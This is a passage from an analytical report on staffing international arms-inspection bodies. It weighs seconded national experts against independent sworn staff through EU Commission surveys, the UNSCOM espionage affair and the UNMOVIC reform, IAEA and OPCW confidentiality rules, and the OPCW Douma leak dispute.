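|---|---|---|---|
| Seconded experts act as independent experts | 74% | 94% | 86% |
| Seconded experts act as member-state representatives | 6% | 2% | 7% |
| Strong loyalty to own Commission unit (former experts: the unit they work in now) | 84% | 98% | 90% |
| Strong loyalty to the Commission as a whole | 69% | 70% | 42% |
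| Strong loyalty to the state or administration at home | 9% | 33% | 72% |
| Strong loyalty to the home ministry | No figure | 73% | 77% |

Nearly all the current Dutch experts felt strongly loyal to their Commission unit, and almost three-quarters also felt strongly loyal to their ministry in The Hague. This dual loyalty may cause little trouble in drafting European legislation, where a ministry and the Commission often have similar aims, but it could matter far more for an inspector whose next site belongs to the ministry that pays him.

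Loyalty to the home administration was much higher among former experts than among current ones. The two groups are different people, so the figures do not show individuals changing their minds, but they fit the authors' view that loyalty largely follows the current job. This is reassuring about officials during a loan, but less so about inspectors who take home what they have learned about other countries' sites.

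The researchers also interviewed 50 current and former experts. Most reported little contact with their home offices, and some had written regularly so that their employers would not forget them. One former Dutch expert heard that his ministry had told its staff to avoid him in Brussels, in case he passed on classified information. Another said that his head of unit at the Commission had used him to leak information to his Dutch employer. Several Dutch and Scandinavian experts believed that France consulted its secondees directly. This is hearsay, but it suggests that the home government's habits matter as much as the terms of the secondment.

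A larger survey followed in early 2011. In *National officials working for the Commission display a surprising amount of independence*, Trondal, Murdoch and Geys (2015) report about 400 replies from the 1,098 seconded experts then at the Commission, or 36 per cent. Respondents rated how far they acted as representatives of the Commission in their daily work, and how far as representatives of their own government. The researchers subtracted one score from the other, and did the same with questions about whose best interests respondents stressed when making a proposal. On both measures the experts leaned towards the Commission.

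The survey by Trondal and colleagues also found only weak support for the main fear about secondment, that people who expect to go home will favour their governments. Treatment at work mattered more. Experts who felt that the Commission treated them like its permanent staff behaved more like Commission officials. A verification body can therefore, at little expense, give secondees the same induction, supervision and access to meetings as everyone else, as far as confidentiality allows.

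These results count against the view that a seconded official is simply his government's agent, but they apply only partly to inspectors. Officials who favour their governments have a reason not to admit it in a survey, and those who dislike the Commission probably do not apply to work there. Research on these experts has mostly used case studies and attitude surveys, as Fleischer's *Oil in the Wheels of the Executive Order* points out, so it shows little about what they do when their government badly wants something. EU member states are also close partners, and few Commission proposals threaten a government as much as a finding that it has a secret weapons programme.

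An average can also obscure the few people who matter most. If only 2 per cent of seconded inspectors would secretly pass information to their governments, a team of twenty would still have a 33 per cent chance of including at least one, which is enough for a leak. That inspector would find it harder to slant a joint report, because the other nineteen can read it.

### When a slanted report pays

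A simple calculation shows how the terms of a loan affect the temptation to slant a report. Imagine an inspector whose government wants him to play down a finding. If he reports honestly, his expected loss at home is the chance that he will depend on that government for his next job (r), times the chance that it will punish him (g), times the value of the career he would lose (L). If he slants the report, his expected penalty is the chance that the body catches him (d) times what he then loses (P). Leaving conscience aside, slanting pays when

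r × g × L > d × P.

The figures in this example are invented. A seconded official has a 90 per cent chance of depending on his government after the secondment. If he does, there is a 30 per cent chance that it will punish him for an honest report, which would cost him €400,000 in pay and pension. His expected loss from honesty is 0.9 × 0.3 × €400,000, or €108,000. If he slants the report instead, the body has a 20 per cent chance of catching him. Dismissal would cost him only €100,000, because his old job is waiting, so his expected loss from slanting is €20,000, which is €88,000 less than from honesty.

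A career employee of the body might have only a 10 per cent chance of needing a job from his government, so honesty costs him an expected €12,000. Dismissal would cost him €400,000 because he has no post to go back to. The expected penalty for dishonesty is €80,000, so he is financially better off being honest.

The next table shows how different rules would change the seconded official's position.

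| Rule | What changes | Expected loss from honesty | Expected penalty for slanting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | €108,000 | €20,000 |
| Teams report jointly, without naming who made each finding | g falls from 30% to 10% | €36,000 | €20,000 |
| The home employer must give him an equivalent post on return | L falls to €100,000 | €27,000 | €20,000 |
| A second inspector repeats key measurements | d rises from 20% to 50% | €108,000 | €50,000 |
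| All three rules together | g, L and d | €9,000 | €50,000 |
| He must resign from government service before joining | r falls to 40%, P rises to €400,000 | €48,000 | €80,000 |

With these figures, better checking alone cannot deter him. Even if the body were certain to catch him, he would lose €100,000 by slanting the report and an expected €108,000 by being honest. Checking still helps, because it may correct the report before it does harm. A guaranteed job at home also protects an official whom the body has dismissed for dishonesty, so the guarantee should lapse in that case, although a grateful government could employ him anyway.

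The Commission surveys suggest that governments rarely punish honest secondees there, since many hardly notice what their secondees do. That would make g small in the formula, which may help explain why expecting to return made so little difference. A government that is hiding a weapons programme, or protecting an ally that is, would surely watch its secondees more closely. Keeping seconded officials away from files in which their governments have a strong interest would reduce g again, but it would leave their expertise unused on some of the hardest cases.

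Resignation is the most thorough remedy in the table because it changes both sides of the comparison. Jeffrey Feltman, an American who once headed the UN's political department, has recommended it for the UN's two most senior ranks below the Secretary-General, where officials can still serve while on leave from their governments. He did not extend the proposal to junior staff, though they also swear to be independent. Requiring resignation would make recruitment difficult for a verification body. A weapons scientist with a permanent laboratory post has little reason to give it up for a contract of one or two years, and may be the only candidate who can do the job.

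## The UN inspections in Iraq before and after 1999

Until 1999, governments lent and paid most of the experts the United Nations sent to Iraq to look for forbidden weapons. Afterwards the UN employed its inspectors itself. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) began work in 1991, after a US-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait. Under the ceasefire terms, Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range of more than 150 kilometres, while the IAEA dealt with its nuclear programme. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). By then Iraq had stopped admitting UNSCOM's inspectors, and newspapers had reported that American intelligence agencies were using UNSCOM to spy.

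### How UNSCOM borrowed its experts

UNSCOM had to start at once, and its founders expected it to finish in about six months. It could not wait for the UN's normal hiring procedures and had little money for salaries. Buchanan (2001), in *Yale-UN Oral History Interview*, said that governments paid the professionals' salaries and the UN paid only those of support staff such as secretaries and travel clerks. An inspector from the British army kept his army salary and received about $100 a day from the UN for his hotel and other local costs.

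When UNSCOM needed someone, its chairman or deputy wrote to a country's mission in New York and asked for a named person or a set of skills. When UNSCOM asked the British Foreign Office to find a new official, a former colleague offered the job to Ewen Buchanan, who had already left the Foreign Office. The Foreign Office paid him. UNSCOM could also borrow an interpreter of aerial photographs for six months, a specialist the UN could not have found among its own staff.

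According to *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000), the secondees signed an agreement not to take instructions from outside governments or share information without permission. The State Department lent Duelfer, an American, to UNSCOM in 1993 as deputy chairman. Washington proposed him and a couple of others, and the chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, chose him after an interview.

UNSCOM relied on willing governments for staff, so a few countries supplied much of it. Buchanan conceded a bias towards Western, "Anglo-Saxon" teams, but said that many other governments had declined requests because they had no suitable experts or could not spare or afford them. UNSCOM's deputy head was always an American. During a crisis in 1997, Russia proposed five deputies, one for each permanent member of the Security Council, but the other members did not agree.

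UNSCOM's commissioners, senior experts who advised the chairman, were also close to governments. Duelfer thought it obvious that the Russian commissioner, who was supposed to speak for himself, was acting on instructions. Hatt (2001) recalls in *Misunderestimated Arms Control* that he served as a commissioner for three years while working at the British defence ministry.

### What UNSCOM achieved

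UNSCOM's seconded experts destroyed many weapons. In early 1999, a panel chaired by Celso Amorim, a Brazilian ambassador, reviewed the inspections for the Security Council. *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999) states that UNSCOM had destroyed or otherwise accounted for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles that Iraq had imported. UNSCOM had also supervised or certified the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions, over 600 tonnes of chemical agent and some 4,000 tonnes of ingredients. The panel concluded that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes has been eliminated". Fourteen of its 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so they were partly judging their own organisations, but later searches of Iraq supported their conclusion.

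UNSCOM did much worse on biological weapons in its first years. Duelfer admitted that it had no full-time biologist until 1994, because everyone was busy with the missiles and chemical weapons that Iraq obviously had. Once biologists joined, they noticed that Iraq had imported tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria and normally buy by the kilogram. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological programme. Governments could lend UNSCOM experts quickly, but only after it realised which ones it needed.

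### The espionage affair

In August 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamal, who had directed many of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq's disclosures in response to the defection persuaded UNSCOM that Iraqi security services were hiding weapons and documents, and it began to study how. The same services guarded Saddam Hussein, so what the inspectors learned about concealment could also help a government that wanted to overthrow him. In December 1998, after months of Iraqi obstruction, the inspectors left Baghdad and American and British forces bombed Iraq.

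Three weeks later, on 6 January 1999, *The Washington Post* and *The Boston Globe* reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's investigation to collect information on those security services. They cited sources in the office of the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* adds that, according to these reports, the information had helped the United States choose targets for the December bombing.

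The Clinton administration confirmed part of the story, saying that at UNSCOM's request it had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept coded radio messages between the security services. On 8 January the *Post* reported that the Americans had passed the messages relevant to disarmament to Duelfer and to Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekéus, and kept the rest. Administration officials blamed Iraq for having the same services protect both the weapons and the regime. In February Scott Ritter, an American former inspector, claimed that the CIA had worked closely with UNSCOM as early as 1992.

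The most damaging report appeared in the *Post* on 2 March. In 1996 UNSCOM had acquired equipment to relay pictures from its cameras at Iraqi factories to its Baghdad headquarters. Citing "knowledgeable U.S. officials", the newspaper reported that the American technicians who installed this equipment had hidden antennas in it to pick up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* notes that, unlike the interception Washington had already confirmed, this was done without UNSCOM's knowledge and had nothing to do with forbidden weapons. The White House and the State Department refused to comment directly, and Annan, Butler and Ekéus denied knowing of any such operation.

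Their denials do not contradict the *Post*, which had reported that UNSCOM did not know. The claim that there were hidden antennas still relies on unnamed officials. It is also unclear how much UNSCOM's leaders knew about the material from the agreed interception that the Americans kept, and how far that material guided the bombing. Buchanan felt that the affair had unfairly discredited thousands of decent people. He said he did not know how much of the reporting was true, and noted that no American official had dismissed it as nonsense.

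Duelfer defended the agreed interception. UNSCOM already used American U-2 aircraft to photograph convoys leaving a site as inspectors approached, and he saw no difference in principle between collecting pictures and collecting radio signals. He has a point about UNSCOM's purpose, since both could catch Iraq moving evidence. But a government that runs the receivers and decides which messages to hand over is also conducting its own intelligence operation.

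### What secondment was to blame for

Secondment made some of these leaks easier. Duelfer said that staff took "a lot" of UNSCOM's information home with them, as many joined for a week or two and then returned to their government jobs. He rejected the charge that governments had planted spies, since UNSCOM had asked for the people it received. But he accepted that they often came from national security establishments, which he suggested were the only places to find experts on ballistic missiles.

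Governments also learned things by helping inspectors. A request for advice on a building revealed an interest in it, whether the UN or a government paid the inspector. The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia ran a support office in Bahrain called Gateway, where inspectors could collect maps and cameras and plan surprise visits in secure rooms. Some inspectors talked to its staff again on their way out of Iraq. From 1994, Israeli experts met UNSCOM's specialists to discuss Iraqi missiles and also supplied information about Iraq's security services.

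The table separates the ways in which information leaked or may have leaked.

| How information got out | Evidence | Would UN contracts have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors told their own governments what they had learned | Duelfer had no doubt that many did | Partly; staff on short UN contracts also go home |
| Governments learned from requests for help | Duelfer acknowledged it | No |
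| The United States kept some of the messages it intercepted for UNSCOM | American officials confirmed the interception and defended keeping the other material | No |
| American technicians hid antennas in camera equipment | The *Post* cited unnamed officials; nobody has confirmed it officially | Only if the UN's own technicians had installed or checked the equipment |
| Iraq paid UNSCOM staff for information | Duelfer considered one case proven | No; that person was on the UN payroll |

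The last row refers to more than one suspicion. When Ekéus went to Jordan to question Hussein Kamal, he brought an UNSCOM translator from Baghdad. Kamal demanded that the translator leave when he heard that the man was Syrian, and later explained that Iraq had been paying a Syrian translator at UNSCOM. Duelfer looked into it and was not sure that this was the man Kamal meant, but information about another person on the UN payroll left him with no doubt about that person.

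Duelfer used these cases to argue that secondees are easier to discipline than UN staff. If a secondee leaked, UNSCOM could telephone his government and have him home in two days. Dismissing a UN employee could lead to a personnel appeal, for which the UN might need evidence that it could get only from a secret source. Recall works well against an official who takes Iraqi money, but not against one who leaks to the government that lent him, because that government has no reason to punish him and can propose a similar replacement. Duelfer was a secondee, which gave him a reason to defend the arrangement as well as experience of running it.

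UN contracts alone would therefore have done little about the American interception, the most serious part of the affair. Still, independent technicians might have found hidden antennas, and a deputy with no job to return to in Washington might have pressed harder to find out what the Americans were keeping.

### The reform

Amorim's panel recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible, according to Springer. The British Iraq Inquiry, which examined the 2003 war, lists the panel's other main proposals: staff would learn about "national sensitivities", intelligence would flow "one-way only", and inspectors would limit public comment to facts and leave political judgements to the Security Council.

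The Council adopted much of this in resolution 1284 on 17 December 1999, though France, Russia and China abstained. The resolution created UNMOVIC and made its staff international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which bars them from taking instructions from outside the UN. It called for technical and cultural training and for recruits from "the broadest possible geographical base". It also gave the Council more control over UNMOVIC's chairman than it had over UNSCOM's. The Washington Institute, a think tank, complained that the emphasis had moved from controlling Iraq to supervising the inspectors.

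Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who had led the IAEA, became UNMOVIC's Executive Chairman and wrote its organisational plan, published in April 2000 (United Nations, 2000). Under the plan, the UN would employ and pay most of the staff. UNMOVIC would also keep rosters of specialists it had trained but needed only occasionally, and give them UN contracts when it called on them. It would use cost-free experts only in special circumstances and with Blix's express approval.

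An expert on a roster could keep his main job elsewhere, which should have made recruiting easier. If that job was at a defence ministry, the UN paid and instructed him during an inspection, but he could still hope for promotion at home.

Under the one-way rule, UNMOVIC would accept intelligence from governments and give none in return. Only Blix and one small office could receive it. The official in charge of the office had to judge whether the information was reliable and useful, and could share sensitive material only with Blix and people he named. The plan left a gap in the rule by allowing "dialogue with providers", in which UNMOVIC could ask for clarification and indicate what interested it. A government asked about one factory could infer where inspectors might go next. Banning questions would have closed the gap but left inspectors with tips they could not interpret.

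A strict one-way rule would also make outside help harder to get. Duelfer gave the example of asking Russian specialists to assess an Iraqi engine, which they could not do without seeing the engine. Such a rule works best if the body has enough expertise to need little outside help.

Recruitment changed under UNMOVIC. In October 2002 a British minister told Parliament that, as far as his government knew, seven Britons worked full-time for UNMOVIC (Hansard, 2002). The UN had recruited all of them directly and did not have to tell the British government about their hiring or qualifications. Seven years earlier, the Foreign Office had found Buchanan for UNSCOM and paid his salary.

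### What the reform cost

By April 2000 about two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left, and Blix thought others might follow. Those still working on government contracts had to compete for posts in the new body. Blix wanted a mixture of old and new staff, and acknowledged that the long break in inspections had already caused a loss of momentum and knowledge. Because UNSCOM had done no work in Iraq for 16 months, many of its seconded experts would presumably have gone home even without the reform.

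Critics feared that more experienced inspectors would be excluded for political reasons. The Washington Institute reported that some Council members wanted to placate Iraq by keeping seasoned arms control specialists out of UNMOVIC, and that Blix was resisting them. UNMOVIC did keep UNSCOM's archives and database, and some of its staff. Buchanan, who stayed on as public information officer, described colleagues searching the old files in 2001 to list every question Iraq had not answered. The files let new inspectors check Iraq's statements against its earlier ones, though they could not fully replace an inspector who remembered how a factory had looked five years before.

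### What UNMOVIC found

UNMOVIC began inspections on 27 November 2002. By the time its inspectors left on 18 March 2003, just before the American-led invasion, they had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which the UN had never inspected. These figures come from UNMOVIC's May 2003 report to the Security Council. The inspectors found a small number of empty chemical warheads, and concluded that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile could fly further than 150 kilometres. Iraq began destroying these missiles under UNMOVIC's supervision. The inspectors found no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its weapons of mass destruction programmes.

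Later evidence supported that finding. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that Duelfer headed from early 2004, searched the country with far more freedom than any UN inspector had. It reported in autumn 2004 that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. The team found some old chemical munitions but no stockpile. But UNMOVIC had not declared Iraq free of weapons. Blix repeatedly told the Council that Iraq had failed to account for some of its old stocks, and that missing records did not prove the weapons still existed.

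The same evidence confirms much of UNSCOM's work but counts against some of its suspicions. In 2000 Duelfer still believed that Iraq had kept part of its arsenal, yet the team he later led found no such stocks. Iraq had given all inspectors good reason for suspicion by destroying weapons without witnesses, contrary to the ceasefire terms, and melting some of the remains into ingots. Buchanan recalled Iraqis pointing to a heap of mangled metal, saying it was 25 warheads and asking the inspectors to believe them. Duelfer's mistake therefore does not show that seconded officials are unreliable.

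### Why the comparison is not a clean experiment

UNSCOM borrowed staff from governments because it needed experts quickly, and it started work within weeks of its creation. UNMOVIC never had to recruit that fast, because Iraq kept it out for almost three years, during which Blix could recruit and train people. Nobody knows whether UNSCOM could have found enough experts by the summer of 1991 if it had hired them on UN contracts.

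UNMOVIC also had an easier task in some respects. Its predecessor had already destroyed most of the known weapons and learned how Iraq concealed things. In 1996 Ekéus had agreed that inspectors would wait outside sites Iraq called sensitive until a senior Iraqi official arrived, which could take an hour and a half near Baghdad. In November 2002 Security Council resolution 1441 gave inspectors immediate access everywhere, including Saddam Hussein's palaces. With an invasion force gathering nearby, Iraq opened sites far more readily than in 1998, and the new staffing had little to do with this.

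Independent staff did not settle the political dispute either. The United States and Britain invaded although UNMOVIC had found no stockpile and wanted more time. The inspections lasted sixteen weeks, which was too short to show whether the one-way rule would have held for years under pressure from the governments that supplied the intelligence.

The IAEA, which mainly employs sworn staff, worked in Iraq alongside UNSCOM throughout the 1990s. According to Amorim, by 1999 it had a coherent picture of the nuclear programme, while UNSCOM still had serious gaps in its knowledge of biological weapons. Yet Kamal's defection had surprised the IAEA as well, and Duelfer had heard Iraqis claim that people from their intelligence services had worked for the agency. A nuclear programme is also larger and easier to detect than a biological one, so the IAEA's clearer results are only weak evidence in favour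 of sworn staff.

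## Security clearances and the handling of secret information

Many of the experts whom governments lent to UNSCOM came from defence ministries and weapons laboratories, so they probably held security clearances. A clearance lets its holder see his government's secrets and imposes legal duties that continue after he leaves the job. A verification body wants a cleared inspector to share what he knows with his colleagues and tell his government nothing, while his government may want him to keep most of what he knows from those colleagues and report back what he learns.

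### What a clearance requires

Clearance rules differ between countries, but the American ones are public and show where the conflicts arise. Americans must sign a lifelong nondisclosure agreement before they see any secrets. While they hold a clearance, they must tell their security office about private trips abroad and close personal ties with foreigners. The government used to reinvestigate clearance holders every five or ten years, but it has been moving to continuous vetting, in which computers regularly search criminal, financial and other records for warning signs. People who have had access to the most sensitive intelligence must also submit writing on related subjects for review before they publish it.

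An official who gives up his security clearance when he joins an international body may escape his government's reporting rules and vetting, but he must still protect the secrets he already knows. If he keeps the clearance, he remains subject to those rules while working mostly with foreigners. An American inspector who becomes close friends with a Chinese colleague, for example, may have to report the friendship and name the colleague. One name may seem harmless, but a government could learn from several such reports who works on which country, and a full list of an inspector's trips would show where the body had sent him. He can keep his promises to both his government and the body only if the government agrees not to ask about his work, and the body cannot easily check that the government has kept its word.

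The duty of lifelong secrecy causes trouble even when an official's own government asks him for nothing. Suppose a former American weapons designer finds a drawing in an inspected laboratory and sees that one of the dimensions would work in a bomb. If he explains why, he confirms a design secret to colleagues from countries without nuclear weapons. American law forbids that, and Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to help other countries make them. He can tell his team leader that the drawing worries him, but she then has to accept a conclusion she cannot check.

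### Site secrets, intelligence and findings

A verification body gets secret information from the sites it inspects and from governments that offer intelligence, and passes it on in its findings. The table compares a seconded official who has kept his clearance with a sworn employee who has none.

| | What only the cleared seconded official can do | What only the sworn employee can do |
|---|---|---|
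| Secrets of the inspected site | Enter areas that an allied host opens only to people whose clearance it recognises; recognise equipment he knows from secret work | Assure a rival host that no security office at home will question her about the visit |
| Intelligence that states offer | Read the original report or the sharpest image, if the provider recognises his clearance, and judge how reliable it is | Use whatever she receives under the body's rules and the provider's conditions, with no separate duty to her own government |
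| Findings | Compare a draft with what he knows from his government's secret files and warn of a mistake | Explain all her reasoning to colleagues and defend it in public, if the body allows, without a review at home |

A clearance helps most with intelligence, but an official who can read the original may still be unable to share it with the accused state. In 2008 the IAEA was investigating documents from member states that appeared to show Iranian work on nuclear weapons. It reported that it had received much of the material only in electronic form and had no authority to give Iran copies. Iran called the documents forgeries. A cleared official might have helped the Agency decide whether to believe them, but could not have given Iran a fair chance to answer them. A less detailed version that the body may show to the accused state can be more useful than the original. UNMOVIC's one-way rule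 for intelligence did not address this problem.

A member state can cause trouble by disclosing part of a confidential finding, even when the verification body has handled it correctly. In 2018 the OPCW examined the poisoning in England of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy who had worked for Britain, and his daughter. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, read out part of a confidential laboratory report that mentioned traces of BZ, an incapacitating chemical, and suggested that BZ had poisoned them rather than the nerve agent Britain had named. *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them right* (2026), an article hostile to those who dispute the OPCW's work in Syria, reports that the OPCW then explained that the BZ came from a control sample used to test the laboratories. The OPCW therefore had to reveal part of its quality control to correct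 the story.

### The IAEA and OPCW rules

The IAEA's model safeguards agreement of 1972 forbids the Agency from sharing what it learns with any state, organisation or person, except the Board of Governors and staff who need the information for their work. The Additional Protocol, a later agreement that gives inspectors wider access, requires a confidentiality system that the Board approves and reviews. The system must cover the staff's conditions of employment and the procedure after a breach.

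The donor government and the IAEA normally negotiate which type of contract a cost-free expert will have. In the Department of Safeguards, however, only type A experts, who are sworn staff, may see information classified as Safeguards Confidential. An expert on a type B contract may not see it, even if he holds a national clearance for his own government's nuclear secrets. The rule lets the IAEA discipline everyone who reads this information, but it cannot cancel the duties that a type A expert may still owe his home country.

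The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) lists the organisation's three levels of secrecy in rising order as Restricted, Protected and Highly Protected. Before sending any such material outside the organisation, staff must make sure the recipient has permission to receive it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's Confidentiality Annex makes the Director-General responsible for protecting confidential information. The Director-General must give a state 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see confidential information about activities in that state, so that it can raise doubts early. But the Annex also entitles member states to receive one another's declarations routinely, so many people outside the OPCW's staff could leak them too. The IAEA, by contrast, does not share its members' detailed declarations.

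If the Director-General finds that an OPCW employee has broken the confidentiality rules, he can discipline the person and, in a serious case, waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. The organisation is not liable for what its staff leak, so a chemical company that loses a trade secret this way cannot claim damages from it under the Confidentiality Annex. A Confidentiality Commission appointed by the Conference considers disputes over breaches that involve both a member state and the OPCW.

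### American loyalty checks at the UN

Sworn staff can also face vetting by their own governments. On 9 January 1953, a few weeks after Trygve Lie had dismissed American staff who would not answer questions about communism, President Truman signed Executive Order 10422. Under it, the UN gave the US government the names of Americans it employed or wanted to hire, and federal investigators checked their backgrounds. In June, President Eisenhower added the International Organizations Employees Loyalty Board to judge the results. The board asked whether there was a reasonable doubt about a person's loyalty to the US government, even though UN staff promise to take no instructions from that government.

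The board only gave advice, which the Secretary-General could in theory ignore. But an executive head who hired someone the board had rejected would have angered the UN's largest contributor. Even Ralph Bunche, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for negotiating armistices between Israel and its neighbours, had to defend himself before the board in 1954, and it cleared him.

Some Americans at UNESCO refused to answer the board's questions, and the Director-General, Luther Evans, himself an American, declined to renew their contracts. The ILO's tribunal ruled in their favour in 1955, but the checks continued because the tribunal had no authority over the US government.

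American courts eventually ended the US government's loyalty checks on Americans seeking work at international organizations. In 1984 a federal appeals court ruled for David Ozonoff, a doctor who wanted to work for the World Health Organization, and held that the loyalty check violated his constitutional right to free speech. In 1986 another federal court barred the government from enforcing the executive order that required the checks. They had lasted 33 years, even though the UN Charter forbade members to influence the staff. Officials from a country without independent courts would probably have had to wait for their government to change its mind.

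These checks were used only to decide whom an international organisation should employ. They weakened independence as a security clearance does, but gave nobody access to American secrets, which is a clearance's main benefit.

### The Douma leak

The OPCW's most bitter dispute over secrecy involved its own employees. On 7 April 2018, during the Syrian civil war, dozens of people died in Douma, a town near Damascus. The United States, Britain and France blamed a chemical attack by the Syrian government and bombed Syria a week later. In March 2019 an OPCW fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. The mission had no mandate to say who was responsible, but in 2023 another OPCW team blamed the Syrian air force.

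In May 2019 a group of academics who doubted the official account published an internal paper by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector. Henderson had studied two gas cylinders from Douma and thought someone had more likely placed them by hand than dropped them from an aircraft. If he was right, rebels might have staged the attack. The OPCW opened an inquiry, interviewed 29 people and reported in February 2020, calling Henderson "Inspector A" and Brendan Whelan "Inspector B". Whelan, a chemist, had written most of the first draft of the mission's report and left the OPCW in August 2018.

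According to the OPCW inquiry, the mission's leader had told Henderson not to contact outsiders about the cylinders. Henderson engaged university professors anyway, let them believe that the OPCW had officially hired them, and gave them a USB drive containing Highly Protected documents. He also showed his paper to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it. The inquiry also found that Whelan kept discussing Highly Protected information with staff after he left, including some who had no need to know it. Both had signed secrecy agreements that still bound them.

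The inquiry called the breaches "deliberate and premeditated", but it did not find enough evidence that either man had given the paper to the website. Neither had cooperated with the investigators. Henderson would not name the people he had shown the paper to, so the investigators could not trace everyone who had read it.

Whelan (2026) maintains he was trying to warn the Director-General, Fernando Arias, that others had manipulated the investigation. The journalist Aaron Maté, who has campaigned on his behalf, sets out more of the dissenters' case in *‘Highly Protected’* (2026). The table compares their account with the OPCW's.

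| | The OPCW's account | The dissenters' account |
|---|---|---|
| The interim report of summer 2018 | Whelan raised concerns, then confirmed in writing that he agreed with the published text | Senior officials tried to publish an altered version of the team's draft, and Whelan stopped them with a last-minute protest |
| The cause of the deaths | A toxicologist consulted for the 2023 report found the symptoms broadly consistent with very concentrated chlorine | German military toxicologists told the team in June 2018 that the deaths did not fit chlorine, and the final report left this out |
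| Whelan's knowledge of the evidence | The mission did most of its analysis in its last seven months, and he left early in that period | The German opinion was critical evidence, whatever came later |
| His contacts with staff after leaving | He wanted to recruit them to a campaign against the final report | He wrote to two officials who had met the toxicologists with him, because Arias had not addressed his concerns |

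Both accounts of the interim report could be true, since Whelan may have protested against one version and accepted another. Maté quotes an OPCW submission to the ILO's tribunal, which said that the toxicologists' Highly Protected information "was not included in the Final Report". This confirms that the information was left out, but not why. Maté also objects that the later toxicologist assessed witnesses' accounts and did not deal with the foam visible on victims in videos. Outsiders cannot easily judge such arguments, because the OPCW keeps its experts anonymous and much of its evidence secret, partly to protect witnesses.

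The OPCW censured Whelan and barred him from working there again. He took his case to the ILO's tribunal, which ruled in his favour in late 2025. According to Almassian's *Whistleblower Vindicated*, the judges set aside the OPCW's disciplinary decisions because it had not properly told Whelan the charges before punishing him. They awarded him 20,000 euros in damages and 2,000 in costs; he had originally asked for 350,000 in damages. Almassian welcomed the judgment but accepts that the tribunal did not decide what had happened in Douma, though some of Whelan's supporters took the ruling as proof that the attack there was staged.

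The correspondence in the case is still uncomfortable for the OPCW. In June 2019 Arias answered Whelan's concerns by reminding him of his secrecy agreement. Whelan reports that when he later wrote to the two officials, Arias's chief of cabinet told them that the "DG's instructions are to not engage with this person". Whelan adds that the chief of cabinet had represented France at the OPCW when France joined the bombing of Syria. This gave Whelan a reason to distrust the only route to Arias that the OPCW offered him, though it does not prove improper influence.

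A body could reduce this risk by letting any member of an inspection team file a written dissent with a few senior scientists who already have access to the evidence and must answer in writing. Whelan could then have pressed his point about the toxicologists without approaching anyone who lacked permission to discuss it. The scientists' answer might not have satisfied him, but the exchange would have left a record for the tribunal or the member states to examine.

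### What can replace a national clearance

NATO and the European Union ask an official's own government to vet him before he sees their more sensitive secrets. If a verification body did the same, a government could remove one of its nationals from a file by withdrawing his clearance. The body can instead vet applicants itself by interviewing them, speaking to former employers, asking about debts and outside income, and repeating the checks every few years. It has no police records, so it still needs help from governments, but it can ask every country where an applicant has lived and let him answer anything damaging. Its questions should be about honesty and dependence on a government, not the political opinions that interested the American board.

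A verification body cannot imprison someone for leaking secret information. It can waive the leaker's immunity, but this helps only if the leaker is within reach of a country whose law punishes the leak. Its main penalty is therefore dismissal, which does little to deter someone whose contract has already ended.

Compartments give each employee only the files needed for a particular task. This limits the damage one person can do and, provided that staff obey the restrictions, makes leaks easier to trace. But compartments can also hide connections. UNSCOM's biologists might have missed Iraq's purchases of growth medium if only the missile team could read the import records. Compartments can also produce badly informed dissent. The OPCW inquiry noted that Henderson had not seen the witness interviews, the laboratory results or the outside experts' work on the cylinders. The OPCW was left defending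 its conclusion with evidence it had not shown him, whether or not seeing it would have changed his mind.

Under the IAEA's model agreement, a state can ask inspectors to read especially sensitive design information on its premises, as long as they can return to consult it. The Agency then has no copy for anyone to steal, which also helps protect the information from governments that attack these bodies from outside. In April 2018, for example, the Dutch authorities caught four Russian intelligence officers trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a car park next to its headquarters. However, a state that keeps the documents could change a page between visits. Inspectors can guard against this by locking the papers in a cabinet under their own seal or, for a computer file, by recording a short code calculated from its contents. If anyone altered the file, its code would almost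 certainly no longer match.

A joint access log records who read each document and when. The inspector and the state's escort both sign every entry, and each side keeps a copy, so neither can alter the log undetected after a leak. The state can also see from the log which documents interest the inspectors. A joint log therefore suits documents that the state already controls, while the verification body should keep a private log for intelligence and draft findings.

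Inspectors can sometimes check a secret object without learning the secret. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on equipment that would measure plutonium in a closed container and show only a green or red light, depending on whether the plutonium met agreed criteria. An information barrier inside the equipment would keep the detailed measurements from the inspectors, who would need no clearance to read the lights. Both sides would first have to examine the equipment, because the host could rig it to show green and the inspectors could hide a recorder in it. The equipment could also test only for what its designers had built it to test, so inspectors would still need other ways to notice anything unexpected.

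## The inspected state's say over who inspects

A host state can protect its secrets by limiting what inspectors see and by keeping particular inspectors out. Under a procedure called designation, a state accepts or refuses a named inspector before that person may inspect there. States have some reason to want this control, because OPCW inspectors have immunities like those of diplomats, and a government that suspects one of them of spying cannot simply arrest and try him. But a government with something to hide can use the same right to exclude the inspectors most likely to find it.

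### How designation works

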